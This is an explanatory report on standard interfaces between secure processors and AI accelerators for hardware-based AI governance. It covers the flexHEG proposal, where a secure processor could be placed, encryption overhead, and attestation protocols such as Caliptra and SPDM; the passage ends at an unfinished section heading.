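# Standard interfaces between secure processors and AI accelerators for hardware-based governance

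## What does a secure processor do beside an AI chip, and why would their connection need a standard?

Hardware-based governance of AI uses the chips that train and run AI models to check or limit what people do with them. These chips, called accelerators, are built for large matrix calculations and include data-center GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) calls hardware a promising lever for governance because chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make, while anyone can copy data and algorithms.

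Several proposals would place a much smaller secure processor beside each AI accelerator. It would check claims about how the accelerator is used and, in some versions, enforce rules. Both tasks require a connection to the accelerator, and accelerators from different makers have different internal designs. A standard interface would be a published specification for that connection, which any maker could build to and any inspector could test against.

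### A claim about training compute

Suppose a developer has promised to train no model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps used to measure the size of a training run) and must now convince a rival government that it has kept its word. The EU's AI Act already puts extra duties on general-purpose models whose training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But the authorities rely on figures that developers report about themselves, as Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

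A rival has little reason to accept such a figure. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how a developer with its own data center could cheat by saying that 80% of its computing power serves customers and 20% trains models, while the whole facility is working on one large training run. Full access to code, data and logs would probably expose the lie, but it would also give the rival the model. A neutral inspector could examine everything and report only whether the claim is true, but Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, think it would be extremely difficult to find one that all the major powers would trust with that much access.

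Under this proposal, the secure processor would do the inspector's job by counting the operations that went into each intermediate result and attaching a signed receipt. Suppose three devices contributed X, Y and Z FLOP to a result. Their secure processors can merge the receipts into one for X+Y+Z, and then into a statement that the total is below some limit L. The rival receives only that statement, so it learns that the developer kept the promise but not the exact count.

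The rival still needs a reason to believe the statement. The secure processor signs it with a private key stored inside the processor and protected by the chip's root of trust, which is the hardware and first code that every later security check assumes to be correct. When the device starts, this first code computes a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the firmware, the low-level code that operates the device. The device can then produce a signed statement of the hash and its own identity, called an attestation, and the rival can compare the hash with that of firmware its experts have reviewed. A secure enclosure surrounds both chips. This physical barrier reveals tampering or responds to it, for example by erasing the keys, so that the developer cannot secretly open the box and extract them.

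Even if all of this works, the count could still be wrong. The fingerprint, or firmware measurement, identifies the code on a device but not the computation that follows. The secure processor also needs a workload report, containing operation counts, memory contents, network traffic or similar data, which has to come from the accelerator or something attached to it. If the accelerator supplies a false count and nothing contradicts it, the secure processor will still produce a valid signature for it, so the link between the two chips matters as much as the key.

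### The flexHEG proposal

The fullest design of this kind is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which was first conceived by the researcher David Dalrymple. A memo from August 2024, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, sketched four parts: a secure processor, inputs about the accelerator's work, tamper detection with a way to disable the chip, and a power source that keeps the detection running when someone unplugs the machine. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, then commissioned three reports, dated April 2025. These call the secure processor the Guarantee Processor. For stronger guarantees, they add an interlock, a component through which all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass. The third report, Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), says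 the technology's most distinctive advantages are in agreements between states.

"Flexible" refers to updates. Petrie and Aarne would let the checking logic change after the chip leaves the factory, but only once a fixed number of named parties, k out of n, have signed the new version. No single state could rewrite the rules. It is still unsettled how often the rules might change. In a talk titled *flexHEG* (2025), Dalrymple wanted authorities to be able to update policies perhaps every ten minutes, so that they could respond to an emergency. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example interval for compulsory firmware updates. Rules and firmware are different things, but an outside connection built for quarterly updates would not support the rapid policy changes Dalrymple wants.

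The original concept was also stricter than the version in the reports. The device would enforce an agreed set of rules by itself and would never need to send information to any authority. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, came to consider key parts of this infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip cannot observe malicious intent, many safety properties of a model are hard to define precisely enough to check automatically, and nobody could justify so much trust in a mechanism not yet widely used. Their broader version includes devices that only prove things, without forbidding anything.

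### Proving and preventing

Verification means proving what a chip has done, while enforcement means preventing it from doing what the rules forbid. In the training case, a verifying system produces a statement that the count is less than L, and the rival government decides how to react if the system doesn't produce one. An enforcing system halts the run when the count reaches L.

Verification and enforcement make different demands on the hardware. For verification, Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient, because nobody could break into a large number of devices without leaving traces for an inspector. To guarantee how the accelerator will be used in the future, the enclosure must also disable the accelerator before an attacker gets past the checks, since an owner who no longer cares about getting caught could otherwise break the seal and carry on. Verification needs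 data to flow from the accelerator to the secure processor, while enforcement also needs a path back for commands that the accelerator cannot bypass.

Software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor that can attest to what it runs, can supply evidence about a training run, but it cannot stop the developer from running another program outside that environment. Petrie and Aarne describe a way to link evidence to enforcement through an offline licence, a signed permission that expires and without which the chip stops working. A regulator renews the licence only after auditors have seen satisfactory evidence.

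Political demand is also split between verification and remote shutdown. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include on-chip verification and four include kill switches, but only two include both. Seven include on-site human inspectors. A specification that required remote shutdown would put off parties that want only evidence, while one without any commands would be of little use to parties that want control. That is a good reason to make control an optional part of the specification.

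### What an interface specification has to fix

A standard must first specify which socket, cable or on-chip link connects the secure processor to the AI accelerator, and how much data that link must carry without slowing the accelerator down.

The messages sent over that link need protection. Each chip must be able to verify that the other is genuine, and nobody in between should be able to read, alter or replay the messages. Existing security protocols already cover much of this.

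Agreeing on what the data means is harder. In the training case, the accelerator sends a count of operations, which chipmakers could calculate in many ways. They might count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation or two, and 8-bit arithmetic at full or reduced weight. Even if they agree on units, receipts can add up wrongly. Petrie and Aarne give an example in which one accelerator performs 2,000 FLOP and passes its result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends the work back labeled 3,000. If the first accelerator adds that label to its own tally, it reports 5,000 FLOP for work that took 3,000. Two chipmakers could each count honestly and still issue receipts that nobody can combine, and then the claim "less than L" would have no fixed meaning.

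The specification must also list the commands that the secure processor may give the accelerator, which could include pausing it, slowing it, or refusing to let a job start. It must define whose signature each command requires and what the accelerator does when the secure processor stops responding. For a device that only verifies, the list of commands could be almost empty.

The last element is a set of tests that someone other than the maker can use to establish that a product behaves as the document requires. Without them, a buyer or treaty partner would have to rely on the maker's claims.

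### The case for a standard, and the case for waiting

Frontier developers do not all use the same chips. One of Petrie and Aarne's design goals is compatibility with different types of accelerators, ideally at short notice, because states might sign a treaty without years of joint preparation. Security features also differ between makers. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security requirements for AI developers, notes that memory isolation and code verification on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a TEE in the host's central processor, whereas a research design called Ascend-CC does not trust that processor and has the accelerator control its own memory. A secure processor designed for one arrangement would query the wrong component in the other.

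Verifiers would gain the most from a common interface. Without one, every government or auditor has to study every maker's design, much of which makers treat as a trade secret. With one, they could run the same checks on each product and put most of their effort into the secure processor, which Petrie and Aarne expect to be far easier to audit than a whole accelerator because it can be small, simple and open source. The verifier would still have to trust, or test, the accelerator's end of the link. A standard makes that unknown part smaller and consistent across products, but it does not reveal the chip's proprietary design.

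Standards also matter for policy. Petrie and colleagues suggest that governments could require tamper protection and attestation in export rules and public purchasing, and they say the lack of applicable standards for such components is often a bottleneck. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay by Ammann and Dalrymple for the American think tank IFP, proposes a three-year research programme of about $30 million to demonstrate the technology and drive agreement on industry standards. Companies would then build to open specifications.

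The main argument against a standard is the time it would take. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building new security hardware into all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027. Negotiations among competitors could add to the delay. A chipmaker can change its own firmware without anyone else's agreement and get it to customers much sooner, though the firmware inherits any weaknesses in the existing hardware.

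A standard could also lock in the wrong design. Ansari describes three ways to count operations on a chip. The first spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the silicon, the second is flexHEG's single processor in an enclosure, and the third reuses the performance counters that chips already contain. The counters would cost least, but Ansari judges them the weakest against an adversary because chipmakers designed them for debugging. For flexHEG, Ansari finds no published figure for how much an accelerator slows down when all its traffic passes through a secure processor. Each approach would need a different interface, so a committee that set a standard today would have to guess which approach to support.

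Some researchers would rather avoid a jointly trusted processor. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose devices at the boundary of the data center that hash all traffic in and out, with passive optical splitters that let each side check the other's equipment. They cite a survey which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance, against a highly capable adversary, that a chip is free of hidden sabotage. This is a serious objection to flexHEG between rival states. Their own design is narrower in scope. It aims to keep the results of undeclared work from leaving through the monitored wires, but does not by itself stop the work.

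The reasons for waiting apply mainly to where the secure processor sits and what it measures. They apply much less to agreeing early on what counts as one operation, which all three of Ansari's designs would need. Delay also has drawbacks. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* warns that hardware security features take years to develop and that customers cannot gain influence over a chipmaker's plans after the fact.

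### What exists in late 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a specification specifically for this connection, and no known working group has formed to write one. Petrie and Aarne discussed the matter in only one sentence, in a passage on follow-up work, writing that standardising hardware and logical interfaces would improve compatibility with new accelerators.

Prototypes have not got much further. The 2024 memo set a goal of compelling demonstrations of complete chips by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention one flexHEG prototype, which takes high-resolution measurements of an accelerator's power use from outside. This is a useful cross-check but hardly tests an interface, because the accelerator does not have to report anything. A year later, in April 2026, Ansari still classed on-chip metering as a research topic and cited an earlier assessment that had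 found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms.

Work on related specifications is more active. In July 2026 the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, released a new version of its *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026) for public review, with a warning not to design products from the draft. A review draft of the *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026) from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, appeared the same month and includes a chapter on AI workloads. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and others have developed TRACE, a format for hardware-backed records of how AI agents and other confidential workloads run. The Linux Foundation now hosts it, according to Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE*. These projects could supply parts for the protected messages and the attestations, but they do not define what information an accelerator should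 send a secure processor about its work.

Under the Weight Custody Manifest, which the security company OPAQUE released in September 2026, a server gives the key to an encrypted model only to machines that have attested to approved conditions. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 accelerator, but Pogorelec explains in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) that the 91 tests in the public suite use synthetic evidence and skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. Tests for a secure-processor interface would have to include that step, because they would need to check the accelerator's answers.

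## Where could the secure processor sit?

A secure processor on the accelerator's own silicon could have access to almost everything the accelerator does, but only the chipmaker can put it there. A separate card could come from another company and fit servers already in use, but it would receive only the data that passes through it or that the accelerator exposes to it. Petrie and Aarne call these integrated and retrofitted designs.

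Data reaches an accelerator by several routes. The fastest connects it to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package and holds the model's weights and intermediate results. Links such as Nvidia's NVLink connect accelerators within a rack. PCIe, the ordinary connection for cards inside a server, typically links the accelerator to the host CPU and to the network interface controller (NIC), which connects the server to the rest of the data center. Operators also monitor and restart machines over a slow management network.

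| Place | Data available there | What it can stop | Who must cooperate | What the interface must carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor outside the server | Power draw or network traffic | Nothing | Data-center operator | Nothing from the accelerator |
| Software in the host CPU's TEE | Code and data loaded through it | Only jobs that use it | CPU and accelerator makers | Attestations and signed logs |
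| Management module | Power and firmware, perhaps samples of memory | Server start-up and power | Server maker and operator | Slow management messages, a little PCIe traffic |
| PCIe card | Memory contents, if the accelerator allows it | Nothing, unless the accelerator obeys commands | Accelerator maker and operator | Memory reads |
| NIC | Traffic leaving the server or rack, plus memory reads | Communication with other machines | NIC maker and operator | All network traffic, encryption keys |
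| HBM | Weights and intermediate results | Access to memory | Memory and accelerator makers | Memory traffic |
| Chiplet or accelerator die | Almost everything, including instructions | Whatever the designers connect to it | Accelerator maker | Internal signals specific to the design |

### Sensors and software

A power sensor like the one in the flexHEG prototype can work without help from the accelerator's manufacturer. Power patterns can help distinguish types of workload, and an owner would find it hard to falsify them without altering the hardware. The optical splitters that Cankaya and colleagues propose provide a similar outside check on network cables. Such sensors can expose a false report, but they can't supply an exact count of operations or halt a job.

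Software on the host CPU is closer to the workload and needs no new hardware. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing ways to record how a developer trained a model. As Petrie and Aarne describe EQTY's approach, security keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software present at the start, and a session key signs the code and data that follow. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against these signatures.

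In April 2025, Nvidia's version of this technology, which it calls confidential computing, worked only within a single server. Nvidia now says it covers a full rack on the Vera Rubin platform. That removes one obstacle to using it for serious training. Petrie and Aarne think software of this kind may be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it. It is also a cheap way to develop checks that engineers could later move to a dedicated processor.

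### The management module and the PCIe card

Some servers already have a standard socket for a small security computer. The Data Center Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) is a replaceable card that holds a server's security functions and its management controller, which operators use to monitor and restart the machine. The card follows an electrical and mechanical standard (Antmicro, 2025) from the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that publishes open hardware designs.

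The module has coarse control over the server. *Project Argus DC-SCM 2.0* (Nguyen, Chang et al., 2023) specifies a version from Lenovo and Cloudflare that verifies its own firmware, then the management controller's, and then the code that starts the host. The host typically cannot power on until the module allows it. The module can also cut power to the main board by withdrawing one signal.

The DC-SCM module's access to the accelerator is much poorer. Petrie and Aarne describe it as a PCIe device that might be able to read HBM, but its connector mostly serves slow management buses. It has seven PCIe lanes, compared with the sixteen that an accelerator normally uses, and the Argus design leaves five of the seven unconnected. At the highest speed in the specification, all seven would carry roughly 28 GB/s in each direction. Copying the 288 GB of memory that Nvidia lists for its current Rubin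 GPU would take about ten seconds, and the GPU could move that much data almost 700 times in the same period. The module could take samples, but it couldn't follow a computation as it happened. It is also off the main data path, so an attacker could falsify its readings more easily.

The module has some advantages for auditors. Antmicro explored versions with Google and IBM based on FPGAs, chips with circuits that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and has since launched a fully open-source design. Petrie and Aarne list FPGAs as one way to build trust, because outsiders can audit a published configuration and the chip's uniform structure may make physical changes easier to spot. However, the standard doesn't guarantee that a module will fit. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators, uses a module that has the same electrical interfaces but is 10% smaller.

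A card in an ordinary PCIe slot could have more bandwidth. Nvidia lets other companies' devices read HBM directly, and each NVL72 tray has eight slots for PCIe drives, some of which may be free. But the data would pass through several components on its way to the card, and a sophisticated attacker might be able to fake it. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia's confidential computing, which protects a customer's model from the cloud operator, also blocked these reads. An interface for this placement would need to let the accelerator recognize the secure processor and open its memory only to that device.

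### The Interlock

A PCIe card depends on the accelerator to answer its requests. An Interlock doesn't, because the data has to pass through it anyway.

Petrie and Aarne argue that a secure processor placed where it can monitor the data passing between accelerators can treat each accelerator as a black box. A large training run divides the work among thousands of accelerators, which must exchange results constantly. Viewed alone, each accelerator may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplications. The exchanges show how these computations combine, and following them requires little knowledge of the chip's internal design. Chipmakers would therefore have to share fewer secrets, and engineers could adapt the system to a new accelerator more quickly.

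This argument is good but limited, because inputs and outputs alone don't show how many operations happened in between. Multiplying the chip's top speed by its running time gives an upper limit. For a closer figure, the host or accelerator must declare what it computed so that the secure processor can check samples.

According to StorageReview, Vera Rubin encrypts data in transit on every bus across the CPU, GPU and NVLink, so an Interlock on one of those links could not read the data it collected without the keys. Petrie and Aarne propose that the secure processor control the key exchange between nodes, but if a chip already encrypts its own links, its maker would have to give up or share that role. The chip therefore could not be a complete black box, and the specification would have to define at least one interface that gives the secure processor the access it needs.

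Petrie and Aarne consider the NIC the most promising component for outsiders to turn into an Interlock. Nvidia's ConnectX-8, for example, processes up to 800 gigabits per second and already contains programmable processors and encryption hardware. NICs can also read HBM directly, and operators can replace them, as Amazon does in its NVL72 systems. A NIC that blocks data can stop any training run that needs several racks.

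But it has no access to traffic within the rack. NVLink carries that traffic, and the newer ConnectX-9 handles traffic leaving the rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. For each Rubin GPU, Nvidia lists 3 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth and 0.45 TB/s of network bandwidth. One rack can perform up to 1.26 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations per second, so at full speed it would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about three months. During such a run, the NICs would handle the training data coming in and the model going out, but none of the NVLink exchanges between accelerators. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take one rack two and a half years, so in practice the run would have to use the network to connect several racks.

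NVLink connections also run from each tray to switches in separate trays, so a secure enclosure whose only exits are NICs would have to surround the entire rack. Larger enclosures are probably quicker to design, but they contain more parts that can fail. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100 accelerators, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days and attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware issues. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing spare accelerators so that the system can keep running after a few failures without anyone opening the enclosure.

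### Amazon's Nitro

Amazon Web Services (AWS) already runs its servers behind this kind of boundary. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, each server has one or more Nitro Cards, self-contained computers with their own chips and firmware. The cards connect to the main board through PCIe, handle all of its networking and storage, and encrypt the network and storage data. The encryption keys are readable only in the cards' own protected memory.

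A separate Nitro Security Chip on the main board lets the cards control the server. It holds the main CPUs in reset until the primary card has verified the firmware, and it prevents those CPUs from rewriting the firmware later. An Interlock that enforces rules would similarly need one component on the data path and another that can keep the machine from starting.

Nitro is the best practical evidence for the black-box argument. AWS uses it with Intel, AMD and its own Graviton CPUs, and on servers with accelerators from AWS and other makers. This works partly because Nitro cards appear to the main board as ordinary devices, such as a storage drive and a network adapter. The processor behind the boundary needs the right drivers, but no special circuit for reporting its work.

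Nitro's task is also easier because it isolates customers from one another and keeps AWS staff away from their data without having to assess what a customer is computing. AWS designs the cards, writes their firmware and controls the buildings they are in. Under a treaty, the other side doesn't trust the owner of the building. AWS (2026) points to a 2023 review in which the security firm NCC Group affirmed all of AWS's security claims about Nitro, but a rival government would probably want to examine the cards itself.

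Amazon and Nvidia are both extending their security boundaries to AI hardware. In 2024, AWS announced plans to bring Nitro's encryption to its own Trainium2 accelerator and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 (Rama, 2024). Nvidia's BlueField-4, a processor for networking and security, includes a system called ASTRA that StorageReview describes as a single control point for large AI installations. Hardware therefore exists in roughly the right place, but each company controls its own version. Nvidia also says it designs the Rubin platform's GPUs, networking and security as one system, which is likely to make it harder for anyone else to replace one part.

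### The cost of moving closer to the chip

An Interlock on NVLink or HBM would cover traffic that a NIC misses, but it would have to keep up with much more data. Petrie and Aarne estimate the burden for an H100 by asking how much of the accelerator's computing capacity it would take to encrypt each route. They assume AES-GCM, a standard method that hides data and also reveals changes to it. The encryption takes roughly 50 operations per byte and the authentication about half as many again, for a total of 75. The calculation is then:

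share of capacity = bytes per second × 75 ÷ operations per second

The H100 performs 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit integer operations per second. At 75 operations per byte, encrypting 900 GB/s of NVLink traffic would use 900 × 10⁹ × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵), or about 3%, of that capacity.

| Route | H100 traffic | Share of capacity | Rubin traffic | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 3 TB/s | 11% | 19.2 TB/s | 8% |
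| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 3% | 3 TB/s | 1.3% |
| PCIe (H100) or network (Rubin) | 128 GB/s | 0.5% | 0.45 TB/s | 0.2% |

Petrie and Aarne's printed formula for PCIe mistakenly uses the HBM figure. The correct value, 128 GB/s, gives their stated 0.5%. Nvidia lists a slightly higher memory bandwidth for the H100, 3.35 TB/s, which would raise the HBM share to almost 13%.

The Rubin shares come from the same formula, but with Nvidia's figure of 17.5 × 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second at 8-bit precision. Using integer operations, as the original estimate did, would give the implausible result that encrypting all HBM traffic takes almost six times the entire chip's capacity. Rubin's integer rate is low because Nvidia has devoted the chip to low-precision floating-point work. Wccftech lists it as only 0.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, about an eighth of the H100's rate.

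Neither version predicts the real overhead, because the headline speeds come from matrix-multiplication circuits, which are poorly suited to AES. An Interlock would use dedicated encryption hardware, as NICs do today. This need not add much delay, since AES-GCM hardware can prepare its cipher stream before the data arrives. The bandwidth figures are a safer guide. Rubin's HBM carries about 43 times as much data as its network connection, so a secure processor that works well in a NIC could be far too slow for the memory. Petrie and Aarne suggest an easier alternative, in which the Interlock reads from a buffer and other hardware handles encryption.

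### Inside the package

HBM would be an excellent place to check a computation from. A processor there could take snapshots of the model and recompute random samples of the accelerator's work. All leading accelerators use HBM, and Petrie and Aarne expect a design for it to transfer between accelerators more easily than most. But current HBM has little or no programmable computing ability, although Samsung and SK Hynix have been trying to add it.

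A chiplet, a small die that shares a package with others, might be more realistic. In October 2025 the chip designer Arm contributed a vendor-neutral specification for connecting chiplets to OCP, according to SiliconANGLE's *Arm joins with Open Compute Project to unveil new chiplet standards* (2025). Arm hopes the designer of an AI accelerator could use chiplets from other companies. One of them could be a secure processor from a supplier that both sides trust, but the accelerator's maker would still have to leave room for it and connect it to the right signals.

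The accelerator die offers the best access and the strongest protection. An attacker would probably need equipment such as a focused ion beam to alter a connection there. Nobody could divert accelerators from the factory without the secure processor, because both would be part of the same piece of silicon.

Suitable processors may already exist on the die. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small cores based on the open RISC-V design, some of which run a management processor with access to the memory controllers. A firmware update could let these cores serve as a secure processor on chips already in use, without new silicon. But Nvidia would have to sign the update, and outsiders would have trouble confirming what firmware does on a proprietary chip. An attacker with physical access might also load unauthorized code by disturbing the chip's voltage as it checks the signature.

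Security built into new silicon could be much harder to defeat. Petrie's design has thousands of security blocks. Ansari explains that each block controls a piece of essential logic and works as a dead man's switch. An attacker would struggle to disable them all, but auditors would also struggle to inspect them, and engineers would have to redo much of the work for every accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting the secure processor in a dedicated block with a published design, inside a chip whose design is otherwise secret.

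### What one specification could cover

The placements differ most in how they obtain large amounts of data. They need similar short messages for identity, reports and commands, and a common format for these already exists in the Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP) from DMTF, an industry body that writes standards for managing computers. DMTF's *MCTP and PLDM Enhacements for OCP Use Cases* compares MCTP's role inside a machine to that of TCP/IP on the internet. MCTP carries several types of message, including those of a device authentication protocol, over different physical connections. In April 2025, DMTF released a new version of its host interface, which works over PCIe, USB, shared memory and two common management buses (DMTF, 2025).

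A management module, a PCIe card and a NIC could therefore use the same messages. A chiplet or a core on the die could too, if its maker provided one of these connections. Software in a TEE could produce reports in the same format. DC-SCM provides an example of how to handle differences between boards. Its newer versions combine many slow signals into one tunnel, and Antmicro (2026) uses that tunnel as an abstraction layer so that customers can adapt the module to their own servers.

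Reading the accelerator's memory could be a second shared part. The management module, PCIe card and NIC would all read it over PCIe, though at different speeds, so one set of rules for permission and addressing could serve all three.

An Interlock needs a different version for each type of connection. One in a NIC handles network packets, while one on NVLink, HBM or an internal bus has to follow that connection's timing and format, some details of which the makers keep secret. Even a standard accelerator module would not remove the problem. Meta's *Sharing a common form factor for accelerator modules* proposed a design that different chipmakers could use, with management connections and up to eight high-speed links, and an Interlock would have to guard every link. The H100 also comes in Nvidia's own SXM format, so a specification tied to Meta's module would not have covered one of the most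 important accelerators.

It makes sense to divide the standard into a common core for messages, an optional part for memory reads over PCIe, and a separate document for each type of Interlock. External sensors would need only the common report format and rules for calibration and timing that let a verifier compare their readings with the accelerator's own reports.

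## How would the processor and the accelerator identify each other and protect their connection?

The short messages that most placements could share require less new design than any other part of the specification. Cloud customers already want proof that the GPU receiving their data is genuine and that nobody can read the traffic in transit, and industry groups have written standards for each step of such a connection. But those groups had a different adversary in mind, which matters a great deal for some of the steps.

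When a server is turned on, its accelerator and its secure processor, which is either on a PCIe card or in the NIC, have no reason to trust each other. Each has to produce a key, prove that the key belongs to a genuine device running known firmware, and agree with the other on an encrypted channel. Until then, there is very little reason to trust an operation count from the accelerator.

### From a fused secret to a signing key

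The Trusted Computing Group's method for the first step is the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE). A chip combines its unique secret with a hash of the first code it loads, and derives a key from the result. That code then does the same for the next layer of firmware. A chip that loads altered firmware derives a different key, so it can't sign with its original one.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* is an open-source root of trust that works this way. A chipmaker builds it into a larger chip, and CHIPS Alliance intends it for data-center CPUs, GPUs, network processors and TPUs. Caliptra is among the first parts of the chip to start, and it goes through these steps:

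1. Its hardware decrypts a secret stored in the chip's fuses, derives the chip's permanent identity key from it, and clears the secret. The chipmaker issues a certificate for this key at the factory.
2. It derives a second identity key by adding "field entropy", random values that an owner can burn into two 16-byte slots after delivery.
3. It checks the signatures on its own firmware. Under the boot-code specification from CHIPS Alliance, startup fails if the maker's public keys don't match a hash in the fuses.
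4. It derives a new key from a hash of that firmware and the chip's security state, which includes whether anyone has unlocked the debugging functions.
5. The firmware repeats the derivation for the next layer.

The derivation in step 4 is:

new secret = HMAC(old secret, firmware hash ‖ security state)

HMAC is a keyed hash, and ‖ means the chip joins the two inputs. Nobody can run the function backward to recover the old secret. Each key signs a certificate for the next one, so a verifier can follow the chain from the running firmware back to the chipmaker.

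Caliptra's firmware check could serve a treaty with little change. The host chip can store a hash of an owner's key in fuses, and Caliptra then accepts new firmware for itself only if both the maker and the owner have signed it. If a treaty body's key replaced the owner's, neither the chipmaker nor the developer could change that firmware alone. Caliptra accepts a list of owner keys so that owners can replace old ones, but it has no k-of-n rule like the one Petrie and Aarne want for updates. The parties would therefore have to produce a joint signature outside the chip.

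Field entropy is also useful. CHIPS Alliance included it to defend against someone who has copied the factory secret. If an inspector burned random values into the chip at installation, a chipmaker that had kept a copy of the secret still couldn't impersonate the chip. The inspector would have to record the new key on the spot, because otherwise an impostor with the factory secret could register a forged one.

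The weak point is the rest of the accelerator. In Caliptra's passive mode, the surrounding chip hashes its own firmware and sends the hashes to Caliptra, which stores and signs them. CHIPS Alliance lists false measurements from the surrounding chip as an attack path and lists no mitigation for it. A newer subsystem mode reduces this risk because Caliptra authorizes each piece of firmware before the chip runs it, so a governance specification should prefer that mode.

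### The conversation between the chips

Once both chips have keys, they need a protocol for using them. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) defines a conversation in which a Requester asks and a Responder answers. The secure processor would be the Requester and the accelerator the Responder. Two further standards take over once the chips have an encrypted session. PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protects the link, and the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) locks the accelerator's configuration. The messages come in this order:

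| Standard | Request | What the accelerator does |
|---|---|---|
| SPDM | GET_VERSION | Lists the versions it supports |
| SPDM | GET_CAPABILITIES | Lists the optional functions it supports |
| SPDM | NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS | Selects algorithms that both sides support |
| SPDM | GET_DIGESTS, GET_CERTIFICATE | Sends hashes of its certificate chains, then a full chain |
| SPDM | CHALLENGE | Signs a fresh random number to prove it holds the private key |
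| SPDM | GET_MEASUREMENTS | Reports its firmware and settings, with a signature on request |
| SPDM | KEY_EXCHANGE, FINISH | Agrees on session keys |
| IDE | KEY_PROG, K_SET_GO | Loads the link's encryption keys, then starts using them |
| TDISP | LOCK_INTERFACE_REQUEST | Freezes its security settings |
| TDISP | GET_DEVICE_INTERFACE_REPORT | Describes the frozen settings |
| TDISP | START_INTERFACE_REQUEST | Begins to accept protected traffic |

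The random number in the challenge prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. When the accelerator signs its measurements, the signature covers a log of the conversation:

L = VCA ‖ request₁ ‖ response₁ ‖ … ‖ requestₙ ‖ responseₙ

The signature covers the opening messages on versions, capabilities and algorithms (VCA), so an attacker who altered them to push the chips toward a weaker algorithm would make the signature invalid. The secure processor can also request many measurements with a single signature at the end, which saves computing time.

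In the simplest exchange, only the accelerator proves its identity. For governance, the secure processor must prove its identity too, since otherwise any device could impersonate one and request to read the model's weights. SPDM supports this through mutual authentication. It also lets a manufacturer skip certificates and load one chip's public key directly into the other in a trusted environment such as a factory. This would suit a secure processor that ships in the same enclosure as its accelerator.

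A measurement can describe permanent boot code, replaceable firmware, hardware settings or firmware settings, among other things. Any governance profile should include the measurement type that can report whether invasive debugging, which might expose or change security keys, is active now or has ever been active since the device left manufacturing. An inspector who visits once a year needs the debugging history more than the current state, but reporting that history is optional.

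DMTF also leaves measurement slots 1 to 239 for makers to use as they like, so slot 5 could hold a firmware hash on one accelerator and a configuration table on another. It fixes the meaning of only two higher slots, one for the debugging report and one for a manifest that describes the other measurements. The maker or another standards body decides the manifest's format. A verifier may therefore not know what a device measured, even after confirming that the measurement came from a genuine device.

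A product could comply with SPDM without supporting certificates, measurements or encryption, because the four commands that every device must implement cover only versions, capabilities, algorithms and retrying a delayed answer. A profile can fix this by making more commands compulsory. OpenPRoT, a project that defines requirements for roots of trust, requires the certificate, challenge and measurement commands and SPDM version 1.2 or later, but it leaves the exchange of session keys optional. A governance profile would have to require key exchange as well.

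The gap matters for the placement that looked most promising for outsiders. NVIDIA (2025) lists the SPDM commands that its network devices support. The devices can send certificates, answer a challenge and sign measurements, but the list is for SPDM 1.1 and has no command for opening an encrypted session. A secure processor could identify such a NIC, but it would need another protocol to communicate with it privately.

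Rival governments may also disagree about which cryptographic algorithms to trust. SPDM refers to American standards such as ECDSA and to China's SM2, SM3 and SM4, so in principle a device could offer both sets. Caliptra's threat model, by contrast, assumes that any algorithm the US standards agency NIST hasn't approved provides no security. A specification for one country's market could choose one set, but a specification for a treaty might need two, with each chip signing its evidence twice.

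The standards are mature enough to build on. SPDM 1.4 includes post-quantum algorithms, which should resist attacks by future quantum computers. CHIPS Alliance has added hardware for two of them, ML-DSA and ML-KEM, in Caliptra 2.1. DMTF published corrections to versions 1.2 and 1.3 in December 2025, so older products have a maintained version to follow. In February 2026 the SPDM documents became an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026), which a treaty could cite without depending on an American industry group's website.

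A standards body can also define its own requests and responses and send them through SPDM. Workload reports could be sent this way, protected by the same session, without changing SPDM itself.

### Locking the accelerator before use

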